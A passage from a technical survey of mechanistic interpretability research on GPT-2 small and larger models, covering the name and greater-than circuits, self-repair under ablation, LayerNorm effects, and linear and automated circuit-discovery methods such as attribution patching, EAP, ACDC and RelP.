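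The position information comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. When Wang and colleagues patched these heads with outputs from sentences in which the position differed, the drop was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When only the name differed, it was less than 8% as large. Induction heads usually copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, but in this circuit their output unexpectedly indicates where that occurrence was.

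Many of these heads function similarly on other text. On repeated sequences of random tokens, L2H2 and L4H11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads did, and L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five strongest induction heads. L0H10 failed the corresponding test for duplicate tokens, although it attends to earlier copies of a repeated name in ordinary text.

The circuit explains how attention routes the names, but much less of what the MLPs do, because Wang and colleagues left them running in every test of the circuit. Ablating the first MLP reverses the model's preference between the names. Ablating any one of the other 11 has little effect, but ablating all 11 together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit's 26 heads therefore can't do the task without the MLPs.

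The mean ablations, activation patching and path patching all recomputed LayerNorm, so their results include changes in its scale. In one analysis, Wang and colleagues multiplied each name mover's output by the unembedding vectors for the two names without applying the final LayerNorm scale. They found that the more a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in that name's direction, with a correlation above 0.81. Omitting the scale doesn't change the signs, but it can distort comparisons between prompts. More complicated approximations of LayerNorm gave similar correlations.

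### How well the name circuit passed its tests

To test faithfulness, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, and the circuit's own heads at positions where they play no part in it. The logit difference changed by 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, and they describe the circuit as achieving 87% of the model's performance.

A smaller circuit, with 13 heads and no negative or backup name movers, did better on this measure and came within 0.1 of the full model. The backup heads would look unnecessary if faithfulness were the only test.

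Completeness means that the circuit and the model still agree after losing the same heads. Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads from both, and then whole classes. The 26-head circuit still behaved like the model, but the 13-head circuit performed much worse because it lacked the model's spare heads. They then searched for sets whose removal would make the circuit and the model differ, adding one head at a time. The largest gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the smaller circuit had similarly large gaps. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what the circuit was missing.

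To test minimality, they looked for a situation for each head in which removing it makes a difference, usually after removing related heads. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's value, with effects ranging from 1.30 for L0H1 to 0.04 for L9H0 and L11H9. The test is lenient because it counts changes in either direction. For example, with L9H9 and L10H0 already removed, removing the third name mover raised the circuit's logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

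Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design inputs that would make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding another mention of John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but the results support the idea that the model relies on detecting duplicates.

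### Comparing two years

In the name circuit, most of the computation that we understand happens in attention heads. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) describe a circuit in which MLPs are more important. They gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is any number above 32.

They built 10,000 prompts from 120 nouns and years between 1000 and 1899. They left out years that the tokenizer encodes as a single token, such as 1700, because the model would not normally predict "00" after "17". On average, the model assigned later years 81.7 percentage points more total probability than earlier or equal years. The cutoff was fairly sharp, with the year just after the start year getting 6 points more than the year just before it.

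For path patching, Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to end in "01" and kept everything else the same. A component that uses the start year then favours any year after 01, including wrong answers. Patching direct paths to the logits picked out the last four MLPs (8 to 11) and head L9H1. An MLP can't read other positions, so heads must bring the start year to the end of the prompt. Patching paths into the MLPs identified seven heads that do this, L9H1 and six in layers 5 to 8.

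Two of these heads, L5H5 and L6H9, are also induction heads in the name circuit. This may explain how they find the start year, since the final "17" also appears earlier, followed by the token "32".

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the real prompt to its paths and the "01" prompt to all the others. The probability difference was 72.7%, almost nine tenths of the original. When they swapped the prompts, it fell to −36.6%. The circuit is therefore necessary for this task and largely sufficient. A longer version, which also traces how early MLPs and heads process the start year, scored 71.5%.

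In the logit lens, the heads raise the score of the start year above that of any other token. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of later years, and MLP 11 does so mainly for the next 50 years or so. MLP 8 acts mostly through the other MLPs. Patching its paths through them lowered performance by 39%, while patching only its direct path to the logits lowered it by 14%. For MLP 10, the corresponding figures are 16% and 56%.

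A few neurons in MLP 10 matter far more than the rest, but none can make the comparison alone. Each neuron always writes the same pattern of scores over the possible end years, and its activation only strengthens, weakens or reverses that pattern. The cutoff has to move with the start year, which requires several patterns. Adding the outputs of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of greater-than, and adding those of the top 100 or 200 gives a clearer one.

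How the neurons read the start year is less clear. Their input is neatly ordered by year when plotted in two dimensions, but deleting those dimensions hardly changed the model's performance. The probability difference was still 64.7% after removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output.

Hanna and colleagues recomputed LayerNorm in path patching but skipped it in the logit lens. They checked whether this mattered by measuring the direct effects of MLP 10's most important neurons with path patching. The patterns were essentially the same but the magnitudes differed, so the treatment of the final LayerNorm changes the strengths of the effects but not the comparison between years.

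The circuit also handles some prompts with different wording. It recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on prompts about wars that "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on prompts about price ranges. On a list of increasing years it recovered only 67.8%, which rose to 90.3% after Hanna and colleagues added MLP 7 and two more heads. The circuit can also be active when it shouldn't be. When a prompt said a war ended in 17YY and called for the year it started, GPT-2 small used this circuit and predicted a year later than 17YY. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

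### Self-repair as an objection to ablation

Ablating a component may barely change the output, even if that component is normally important, because later components can compensate for it. Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they ablated all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

Other heads had taken over. Several that had contributed little now raised the logit difference, and L10H7, which had lowered it, now raised it slightly. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of these heads backup name movers, using a cutoff they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble regular name movers. Of the others, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts, but did not test this.

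Removing the three name movers barely changes the answer, even though they matter, because other components compensate. Path patching avoids much of this problem by fixing the outputs of all the other heads while measuring a direct effect. MLPs and LayerNorms can still compensate because they are recomputed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text, in models that included GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, Llama and several sizes of Pythia. They resample-ablated one head at a time and measured

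$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit even rose after the ablation.

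Their measure mixes two treatments of LayerNorm. The direct effect uses the frozen scale, while the change in the logit comes from a new run with every LayerNorm recomputed. A change in the final scale therefore counts as self-repair, even if no later head or MLP responds. With $S$ and $S'$ as the final scales before and after the ablation, and no other response, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

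In the four-number example from the discussion of LayerNorm, the frozen scale predicted that removing component $c$ would lower the output by 1.789, but the real drop was 0.683. By Rushing and Nanda's definition, the 1.106 difference is self-repair, even though it arose because the smaller divisor amplified the rest of the stream, not because anything took over from $c$.

Real changes in scale are usually much smaller, but they affect the whole logit. If the scale falls by 2% and two tokens differ by 10 logits, the difference grows by about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda consider a head's direct effect large when it exceeds 1. They examined one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was greatest. The final scale fell for 90.66% of these tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. A head that helps predict the right token often writes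 in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it reduces the stream's norm.

Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% of self-repair to the change in LayerNorm's scale, but in their appendix they base this figure on LayerNorm's repair as a share of the head's direct effect. They limited that share to between 0 and 100% for each token because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They present the figure as evidence that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate.

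They also found neurons that partly cancel an earlier head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, their combined effect is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. In GPT-2 small and three other models, a small number of neurons in the last MLP accounted for large amounts of repair, though the neurons differed between prompts. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens.

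Rushing and Nanda think circuits can still be found despite self-repair. A few components matter much more than the rest, so partly underestimating their importance will rarely hide them, though it can affect borderline cases. Repair can be nearly complete on a narrow task, as it is with the name movers. For ablations, they recommend either freezing LayerNorm or replacing activations with values other than zero. Freezing LayerNorm removes the artefact caused by its changing scale, but also removes any real use the model makes of that change.

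### Repair or a standing opposition

The neuron that subtracts 0.7 was already counteracting the head before the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair works this way and doesn't require a backup mechanism to switch on. Ablation removes the signal that some later components were counteracting, so their opposition disappears too.

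One ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, so they varied the strength of the intervention. In GPT-2 small they used pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. They called name movers L9H6 and L9H9 the core and mixed the core's activation on one prompt, $a(x)$, with its activation on the other, $a(x')$:

$$a(\lambda) = \frac{1+\lambda}{2}\,a(x) + \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\,a(x')$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run. At 0 the core doesn't distinguish between the prompts, and at −1 it favours the wrong name. At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured a later head's contribution by replacing its output with the one from the other prompt, where the core had the mirror-image setting. The contribution is how much this lowers the model's preference for the right name. Their law says that it changes along a straight line:

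$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution of head $r$ when the core's signal is absent, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the head's contribution depends on that signal. A negative $\gamma_r$ means the head contributes more as the signal weakens. If a backup started only when the core failed, its contribution would instead stay flat as the signal weakened and then jump.

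Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in layers 10 and 11, where the core's output can reach them. All but L11H6 are in the 26-head circuit from 2022. Seven of the ten fitted the law, all with a negative $\gamma_r$. L10H7 had the largest in magnitude, at −0.89, more than twice the other six added together, so most of the release seems to come from copy suppression. Of the other three heads, L10H1 and L10H6 barely responded, while L11H10 responded along a curve that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled L10H7.

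The lines also predicted the results at doses of 0.5 and −0.5, which Ahmad and colleagues had not used to fit them. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might have predicted the results equally well. The set of heads that passed also depends somewhat on the normal run. Without it, two of the reachable heads no longer qualified, and one head from an earlier layer qualified even though the core can't affect it.

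The results are good evidence against a sudden switch to backup heads in this experiment, but they don't rule out compensation. A head whose contribution grows steadily as the name movers weaken still makes up for part of their loss. A head with a negative slope may still have favoured the right answer in the normal run, if its own contribution was large enough to keep the total positive.

The doses explain why ablations can be hard to compare. On average, mean-ablating L9H6 or L9H9 is close to a dose of 0, but the dose varies between prompts. It falls outside the range from −1 to 1, where Ahmad and colleagues claim the law holds, for 40% of prompt pairs with L9H6 and 8% with L9H9.

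Ahmad and colleagues worked mostly on four larger models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, which had to judge statements true or false. In these models they studied individual neurons and directions within attention heads and MLPs. Of 81 components that could respond to the core, 68 had a reliable slope, which was negative in 52 and positive in 16.

The weights partly predict these slopes. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction that the core writes with the directions that each later component reads. The rank correlation between this alignment and the size of $\gamma_r$ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across models. Alignment doesn't predict the sign of $\gamma_r$, so it can't distinguish a component that opposes the core from one that reinforces it. It also correlates about as strongly with a component's contribution in the normal run, so it indicates general influence as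 well as repair.

Ahmad and colleagues recomputed normalisation in these experiments, then estimated how much of the effect it could explain for one component in each of three larger models. Renormalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the component's contribution, and in half the cases it would have pushed the contribution the other way. Dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, so renormalisation also can't explain why some components' contributions to the right answer went from negative to positive, or why L10H7's contribution changed sign after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers.

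The 4.5% doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because the experiments differed. Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads on ordinary text and measured the logit of the correct token, while Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the core's signal between matched prompts and measured the gap between two answers. Removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, but an exchange need not, because it replaces one typical activation with another. Ahmad and colleagues say that the LayerNorm effect is real for deletions and that researchers should control for it. Neither paper measured LayerNorm's share of the repair on the name task in GPT-2 small.

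## Linear estimates of what an intervention would do

Testing the effect of removing or replacing a component requires running the model again. On a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 2,160 combinations of a head and a position, and 552,960 combinations of an MLP neuron and a position, so testing each one soon becomes impractical. Researchers often estimate the effects instead, using activations and gradients recorded in a few runs. These estimates all treat some part of the model as linear, but they differ in which part and in how they handle the LayerNorm scale.

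### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The logit lens, introduced in a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, converts the residual stream after a middle layer into a provisional prediction. It normally applies the final LayerNorm before the unembedding. If "Mary" already has the highest score after layer 10, the model seems to have computed the answer by then. The LayerNorm scale hardly affects this kind of conclusion, because it divides every token's score at a position by the same number, and only the constant that folding adds for each token can change their order. The scale does affect how confident the prediction looks.

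Direct logit attribution (DLA) does the same for a single component. Let $x$ be the final residual stream, $c$ the component's contribution to it, $s(x)$ the LayerNorm scale and $\tilde W_U$ the folded unembedding. DLA and the direct effect (DE) are then

$$\text{DLA}(c) = \tilde W_U\,\frac{c}{s(x)}, \qquad \text{DE}(c) = \tilde W_U\left(\frac{x}{s(x)} - \frac{x-c}{s(x-c)}\right)$$

The only difference is whether we recompute the final LayerNorm. If we keep $s(x)$ as the last divisor after removing $c$, the direct effect becomes DLA. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

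$$\text{DE}(c) - \text{DLA}(c) = \left(1 - \frac{s(x)}{s(x-c)}\right)\text{DLA}(x-c)$$

The error is the relative change in the scale multiplied by the contribution of everything else in the stream. As in the self-repair measurements, a 2% fall in the scale can add about 0.2 to a logit of 10, which would halve the direct effect of a head with a DLA of 0.4. This helps explain how small changes in the scale can make DLA off by half on average for GPT-2 small's heads, as Baroni and colleagues measured.

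### When later layers erase a head's output

A component's contribution stays in the sum that makes up the final stream, but a later component can add its negative. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a GPT-2-style model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. To measure how much of a head's output $b$ remained in the stream $a$ at some later point, they used the projection ratio

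$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}$$

For head L0H2, this ratio was close to 1 until the end of layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed about 91% of its output. To check that they were responding to L0H2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted its output from the input to these heads' values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91.

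Erasure makes DLA misleading. On 30 text samples, Janiak and colleagues measured L0H2's contribution to the gap between the model's top two predictions, and the contribution the erasing heads made in response to L0H2. The two had a correlation of −0.70, and the second cancelled about 61% of the first on average.

They then searched for prompts on which L0H2 would look important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and according to DLA, L0H2 helps it to prefer "bottom" to "top". But the head made the same apparent contribution when its input came from any of 300 unrelated texts, so it can't have been using the sentence about the cupboard. The same happened on three other prompts. For comparison, they tested the head with the highest DLA on each prompt, and unrelated input drastically changed its contribution, as expected.

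Treating LayerNorm exactly wouldn't fix this, because the exact direct effect only removes L0H2's output from the final stream and leaves the negative copy in place. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on prompts with different correct answers, so that constant contributions cancel, and also using activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, and we don't know how common erasure is in GPT-2 small. But GPT-2 small does have later components that oppose earlier ones, such as the copy-suppression head L10H7, so a large DLA value in that model also needs checking.

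### Attribution patching as a first-order expansion

DLA leaves out whatever later layers do with a component's output. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, describes a way to estimate the whole effect of a patch. Let $L(a)$ be the logit difference on prompt $x$ as a function of one activation $a$, with everything downstream of $a$ recomputed. Activation patching changes $a$ from its value on $x$ to its value on a second prompt, $x'$. The first-order Taylor expansion of $L$ gives

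$$L(a(x')) - L(a(x)) \;\approx\; \big(a(x') - a(x)\big)^{\top}\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\right|_{a=a(x)}$$

We need one forward pass on each of the two prompts to record the activations, and one backward pass on $x$ to get the gradients. The backward pass computes the gradient with respect to every activation at once, so these three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every possible patch. Each estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum.

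Activation patching needs a forward pass for each patch. Attribution patching needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, which together take about as much compute as four forward passes. For the 2,160 combinations of head and position in a 15-token prompt, activation patching therefore takes about 540 times as much compute. Nanda estimates that the ratio would be about 30,000 for the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt.

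The estimate for a head across the whole prompt is the sum of its estimates at each position, and the estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads. We can't add estimates for heads in different layers, though, because the estimate for an early head already includes its effects through later heads.

Nanda tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and a second version in which Mary gives the bag. Swapping the roles and averaging over both directions removes any constant preference for one name. LayerNorm's folded bias alone raises the logit for "John" relative to "Mary" by about 1, out of a total logit difference of about 3. However, with such symmetrical pairs, a patch can look helpful merely by doing damage. If the logit difference is −3 on one prompt and 3 on the other, wiping out all the logits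 gives 0, which looks as if the patch had produced half the effect.

The approximation was good for the outputs of heads, their queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and most whole layers. Nanda could recover the broad outline of the name circuit with it. The approximation was poor for the full residual stream and the first MLP. Later layers of GPT-2 small use the first MLP's output much as they would use a token embedding, and a point partway between two token embeddings may not mean anything, so there is little reason to expect a linear approximation to work there.

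### Why LayerNorm affects large patches

Nanda attributes part of the linear estimate's failure on the residual stream to LayerNorm, whose derivative removes any change along the stream's own direction. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream and nearly perpendicular to the rest, as unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions tend to be, so the derivative removes little of a change to that output. But a patch to the whole stream also replaces the part along the stream's direction, which the derivative ignores.

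We can work out the size of the error for a patch just before the final LayerNorm. Let $m$ and $m'$ be the logit differences on the two prompts, leaving out constant biases. Let $k = s(x')/s(x)$ be the ratio of the two scales, and $\theta$ the angle between the two centred streams. Then the change in the logit difference is

$$\underbrace{m' - m}_{\text{exact}}, \qquad \underbrace{k\,(m' - m\cos\theta)}_{\text{tangent}}, \qquad \underbrace{k\,m' - m}_{\text{frozen scale}}$$

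Suppose the two scales are equal, $m$ is −3 and $m'$ is 3, so the true change is 6. If the angle between the streams is 60 degrees, the tangent approximation predicts 4.5. If the streams are more alike, with a cosine of 0.9, it predicts 5.7. The frozen scale gives exactly 6 in both cases. The frozen scale can be badly wrong when we remove a component, but here we swap one typical stream for another, so the scale may hardly change.

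Nanda was surprised that patches near the end of the model didn't work almost perfectly. The formula suggests that the final LayerNorm introduces limited error unless the two streams point in quite different directions or have very different scales. The effect of an early patch passes through many more LayerNorms, and the errors can build up. But LayerNorm may not be the main source of error, since Baroni and colleagues found attribution patching no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 small without LayerNorm.

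### Saturation and interactions

Softmax attention causes a different problem. If the other scores stay fixed, the weight $A$ on one position is a sigmoid function of its score. The slope of this function is $A(1-A)$, so the curve is steep in the middle and saturated, meaning almost flat, where $A$ is near 0 or 1. We can use this slope to compare the linear estimate with the true effect for a few patches.

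| Attention weight before and after | True change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

The estimate is good for the moderate change. When the weight starts in the steep part and ends in the flat part, the estimate is more than twice the true value and would take the weight above 1. The last case is the most troublesome, because the estimate makes a patch that moves a head's attention from one word to another look almost irrelevant. GELU neurons with strongly negative inputs have the same problem. So does a token's probability, if we use it as the measure, when it is already close to 1.

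A linear estimate also leaves out interactions. A name mover needs its query to carry information about which name occurs twice, and its keys to carry information about where the names are. If its output depends on the product of two such signals and both are absent, supplying either one alone does nothing. Supplying both has a large effect, but the two linear estimates still sum to zero. Activation patching also misses this effect if we patch one activation at a time, but it can find it if we patch both together.

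According to Nanda, the response of the name circuit's backup heads is strongly nonlinear partway through a patch but largely cancels over the full step. The linear estimate therefore gives these heads a large effect that doesn't appear in activation patching. Nanda considers this an advantage because it draws attention to heads that are only redundant.

### From testing every edge to estimating them

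The hand-made circuits also specify which components feed into which, so automated searches usually score edges as well as components. An edge links a component's output to a later head's queries, keys or values, to a later MLP, or to the final output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with real interventions. Their algorithm, ACDC, works backwards from the output. It replaces the value one edge carries with the value from a second prompt and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently before testing the next one. Because ACDC runs the model for each test, LayerNorm always uses its true scale.

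ACDC recovered most of the circuits that people had already found by hand, and it produced an outline of how GPT-2 small chooses gendered pronouns. It needs about one forward pass per edge for each batch of prompts, and the number of edges grows roughly as the square of the number of components. The order in which ACDC tests edges can affect the results, because each test depends on which edges it has already removed.

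Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these tests with gradients. Their method is edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the score is

$$\text{EAP}(u\to v) = \left|\big(u(x') - u(x)\big)^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,(\text{input of } v)}\right|$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts. Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair are enough to score all 32,491 edges, after which we keep as many of the top ones as we like. The approximation here includes LayerNorm's derivative.

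EAP can't use every measure of the output. Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence for ACDC, but this measure is zero when the model's predictions are unchanged and positive otherwise. It is therefore at its minimum for the unmodified model, where all its gradients are zero, so EAP would give every edge a score of zero. Syed and colleagues used measures such as the logit difference instead.

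They tested both methods on the name task, the year task and a task in which a small four-layer model completes Python documentation. They treated the hand-made circuits as correct and measured how well each method separated edges inside the circuit from edges outside it. EAP did best on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did best on the other. In the name task, only six edges outside the hand-made circuit had signed EAP scores beyond ±0.25.

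EAP did well even though its estimates of the interventions' effects were inaccurate. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with real activation patching on the documentation task, because the model there is small enough to patch every edge. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large as those effects. For the worst outliers, the effect rose quickly at the start of a gradual patch and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

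Syed and colleagues don't fully explain why the approximation beats the method it approximates. Part of the reason must be that finding a circuit only requires the important edges to rank near the top, even if their scores are wrong. The comparison with the hand-made circuit may also favour EAP on the name task, because that circuit includes backup heads, which a linear estimate tends to flag and a real intervention can miss. Syed and colleagues call human-made circuits imperfect. On the documentation task, they found that running EAP and then ACDC on the remaining edges did better than EAP alone.

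### Averaging the gradient along a path

EAP uses the slope at one end of the patch. EAP-IG, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. "IG" stands for integrated gradients, an older technique for explaining predictions. For a single activation, the estimate approaches the exact change as the number of points grows, because integrating a function's slope from one point to another gives the total change. In the example where attention rises from 0.01 to 0.99, the slope at the start predicted a change of 0.09, while averaging the slopes at ten evenly spaced points predicts 0.98, correct to two decimal places.

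The result is only approximate for a whole model. To score every edge at once, EAP-IG moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other, so all the activations change together. The average slope for an edge is therefore measured while everything else is changing too, whereas activation patching changes only that edge. Using more points also takes more compute, with about one forward and one backward pass per point.

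The result still depends on the prompts, even with a more reliable gradient. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used EAP-IG to find separate circuits for different versions of the name task, such as those with two or three people. They kept the top 5% of edges and tested each circuit on another version's prompts. In six of the seven pairs in GPT-2 small, only one of the two circuits worked on the other version, and in the seventh neither did. On simple repeated sequences, both circuits worked on the other version in all three pairs.

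### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear functions. It multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. For GPT-2, the coefficients come from an ordinary backward pass with two substitutions.

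The first approach is to hold the LayerNorm scale constant, as Ali and colleagues did to explain predictions. This replaces the tangent approximation with a constant scale, which is exact for patches that don't change the scale.

The second substitution applies to the GELU, which computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The true slope is $\Phi(x) + x\,\Phi'(x)$, but RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ constant and uses it as the slope. At an input of −1, the true slope is −0.08, while RelP's coefficient is 0.16. If a patch raises the input from −1 to 1, the output rises by 1. The true slope predicts a fall of 0.17, while RelP predicts a rise of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign. RelP's coefficient gives exactly the right change when a patch sets the neuron's input to zero.

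Relevance propagation also has a rule that holds attention weights constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not use it in these experiments, so softmax saturation remains a problem for RelP.

They compared both methods with real activation patching on 100 prompt pairs from the name task. The table gives each method's correlation with the real effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

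| Patched activation | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention output | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
| MLP output | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

In GPT-2 small, RelP's estimates correlate with the real effects much better than attribution patching's do for the residual stream and MLPs, and slightly worse for attention. Attribution patching's correlation of 0.195 for MLPs fits Nanda's observation that only the first MLP was a serious problem, because one component with a large effect and a bad estimate can greatly lower the correlation. Correlation also ignores errors in overall scale, so a method whose estimates were always twice the real effect would score 1.

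Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed the treatment of LayerNorm and of the GELU together, so these figures don't show which change helped. The GELU rule probably accounts for much of the improvement, since removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching in Baroni and colleagues' experiment. The results for Qwen2-7B, a newer and much larger model, suggest that an estimate that works in GPT-2 small may not work in other models.

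RelP can also perform about as well as integrated gradients with a fraction of the computation. On a grammar task in the small model Pythia-70M, the two methods found about equally faithful circuits, although integrated gradients used ten steps. But users have to choose suitable RelP rules for each model architecture.

### Training the choice of components

All of these methods except ACDC score each component or edge as if the others would stay in place. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, instead train a set of gates, one for each component or edge, all at the same time. A gate $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 mixes a head's normal output $h_i$ with random noise $\epsilon_i$:

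$$\hat h_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

The noise has the same mean and variance as the head's outputs on a batch of prompts. Training adjusts only the gates, not the model's weights. It rewards predictions close to the original model's and penalises the amount of information that passes through the gates. This trade-off is known as an information bottleneck. After training, the components whose gates are most open form the circuit.

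IBCircuit uses gradients to adjust the gates, but it measures the effect of each setting by running the model, with LayerNorm recomputed on the noisy stream, so it isn't a linear estimate. LayerNorm's scale may be unusual during training, since an even mixture of two independent signals has half the variance of either one. The method needs no second set of prompts for training, but Bian and colleagues trained for 1,300 epochs to select heads and 3,000 to select edges.

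On GPT-2 small, IBCircuit recovered the hand-made circuit for the name task better than ACDC, attribution patching and an earlier method that learns which components to keep, but ACDC did better on the year task. In the faithfulness tests on heads, IBCircuit preserved more of the name task's logit difference than the other methods when it could keep only a few heads. Above 90 heads it preserved less than they did, though its logit difference was still about 4. On the year task, it matched ACDC with more than 70 heads and did worse with few. Bian and colleagues suggest that the year task is harder for their method because it has many correct answers.

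At the level of edges, IBCircuit beat ACDC and EAP on both tasks. Even with very few edges, its circuits for the year task gave later years over 50 percentage points more probability than earlier or equal ones, and the KL divergence from the full model stayed below 0.15. All the circuits were tested by patching in activations from a second set of prompts, so the advantage doesn't depend on the noise used in training.

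### Screening and checking

A linear estimate is good enough for choosing which activations to test. Nanda recommends then patching the ones with the largest estimates. For the neurons of GPT-2 small on a 15-token prompt, this reduces the number of runs from more than half a million to perhaps a few hundred. An overestimate leads to one unnecessary run. An underestimate is worse, because we may never test an important neuron whose estimate is close to zero.

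*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss important components, and modifies the method to deal with both. It also provides a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected. Even without that method, we can patch a random sample of the rejected candidates. If 300 of them show no sizeable effect, we can be about 95% confident that no more than 1% of the rejected candidates have one, although 1% of half a million candidates is still about 5,000.

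A claim about the size of an effect needs a real intervention, because EAP's scores were far from the true effects on the documentation task. A claim that a component doesn't matter also needs one, especially if the component works through attention weights close to 0 or 1, or together with another component. There is little reason to use attribution patching on whole residual streams or the first MLP, where it is least reliable. Actually patching the stream at the start of every layer, at every position of a 15-token prompt, takes only 180 runs.

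## Fine-tuning LayerNorm out of the model

The estimates in the previous section all approximate LayerNorm in the original GPT-2 small. Another option is to change the model until the approximation becomes exact. In 2024, Heimersheim did this by fine-tuning GPT-2 small (continuing its training for a short time) until every LayerNorm scale could be a constant. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in a 2025 preprint, and a revised version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

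Both replace LayerNorm with the average-scale approximation:

$$\text{LN}_{\text{const}}(x) = \frac{\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,x}{\bar s} + \beta$$

Since $\bar s$ is a fixed number, we can fold the division into the next matrix along with the rest of LayerNorm, which leaves no separate step. Replacing every LayerNorm this way at once breaks the model, so the method has to let the model adapt gradually.

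### One LayerNorm at a time

Heimersheim first fine-tuned GPT-2 small for about 200 steps with LayerNorm intact, each step covering about half a million tokens of OpenWebText. He then replaced one scale at a time and continued training so the loss could recover. He started with the 12 LayerNorms before the MLPs, then those before attention, and ended with the final LayerNorm.

He split each LayerNorm before attention into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values. He could then make the scale constant for the queries and keys while keeping the true scale for the values. This helped because the values were more sensitive to losing the true scale. A likely reason is that softmax limits the effect of an oversized key, whereas a head's output grows in proportion to its values. With the split, GPT-2 small has 37 scales to replace instead of 25.

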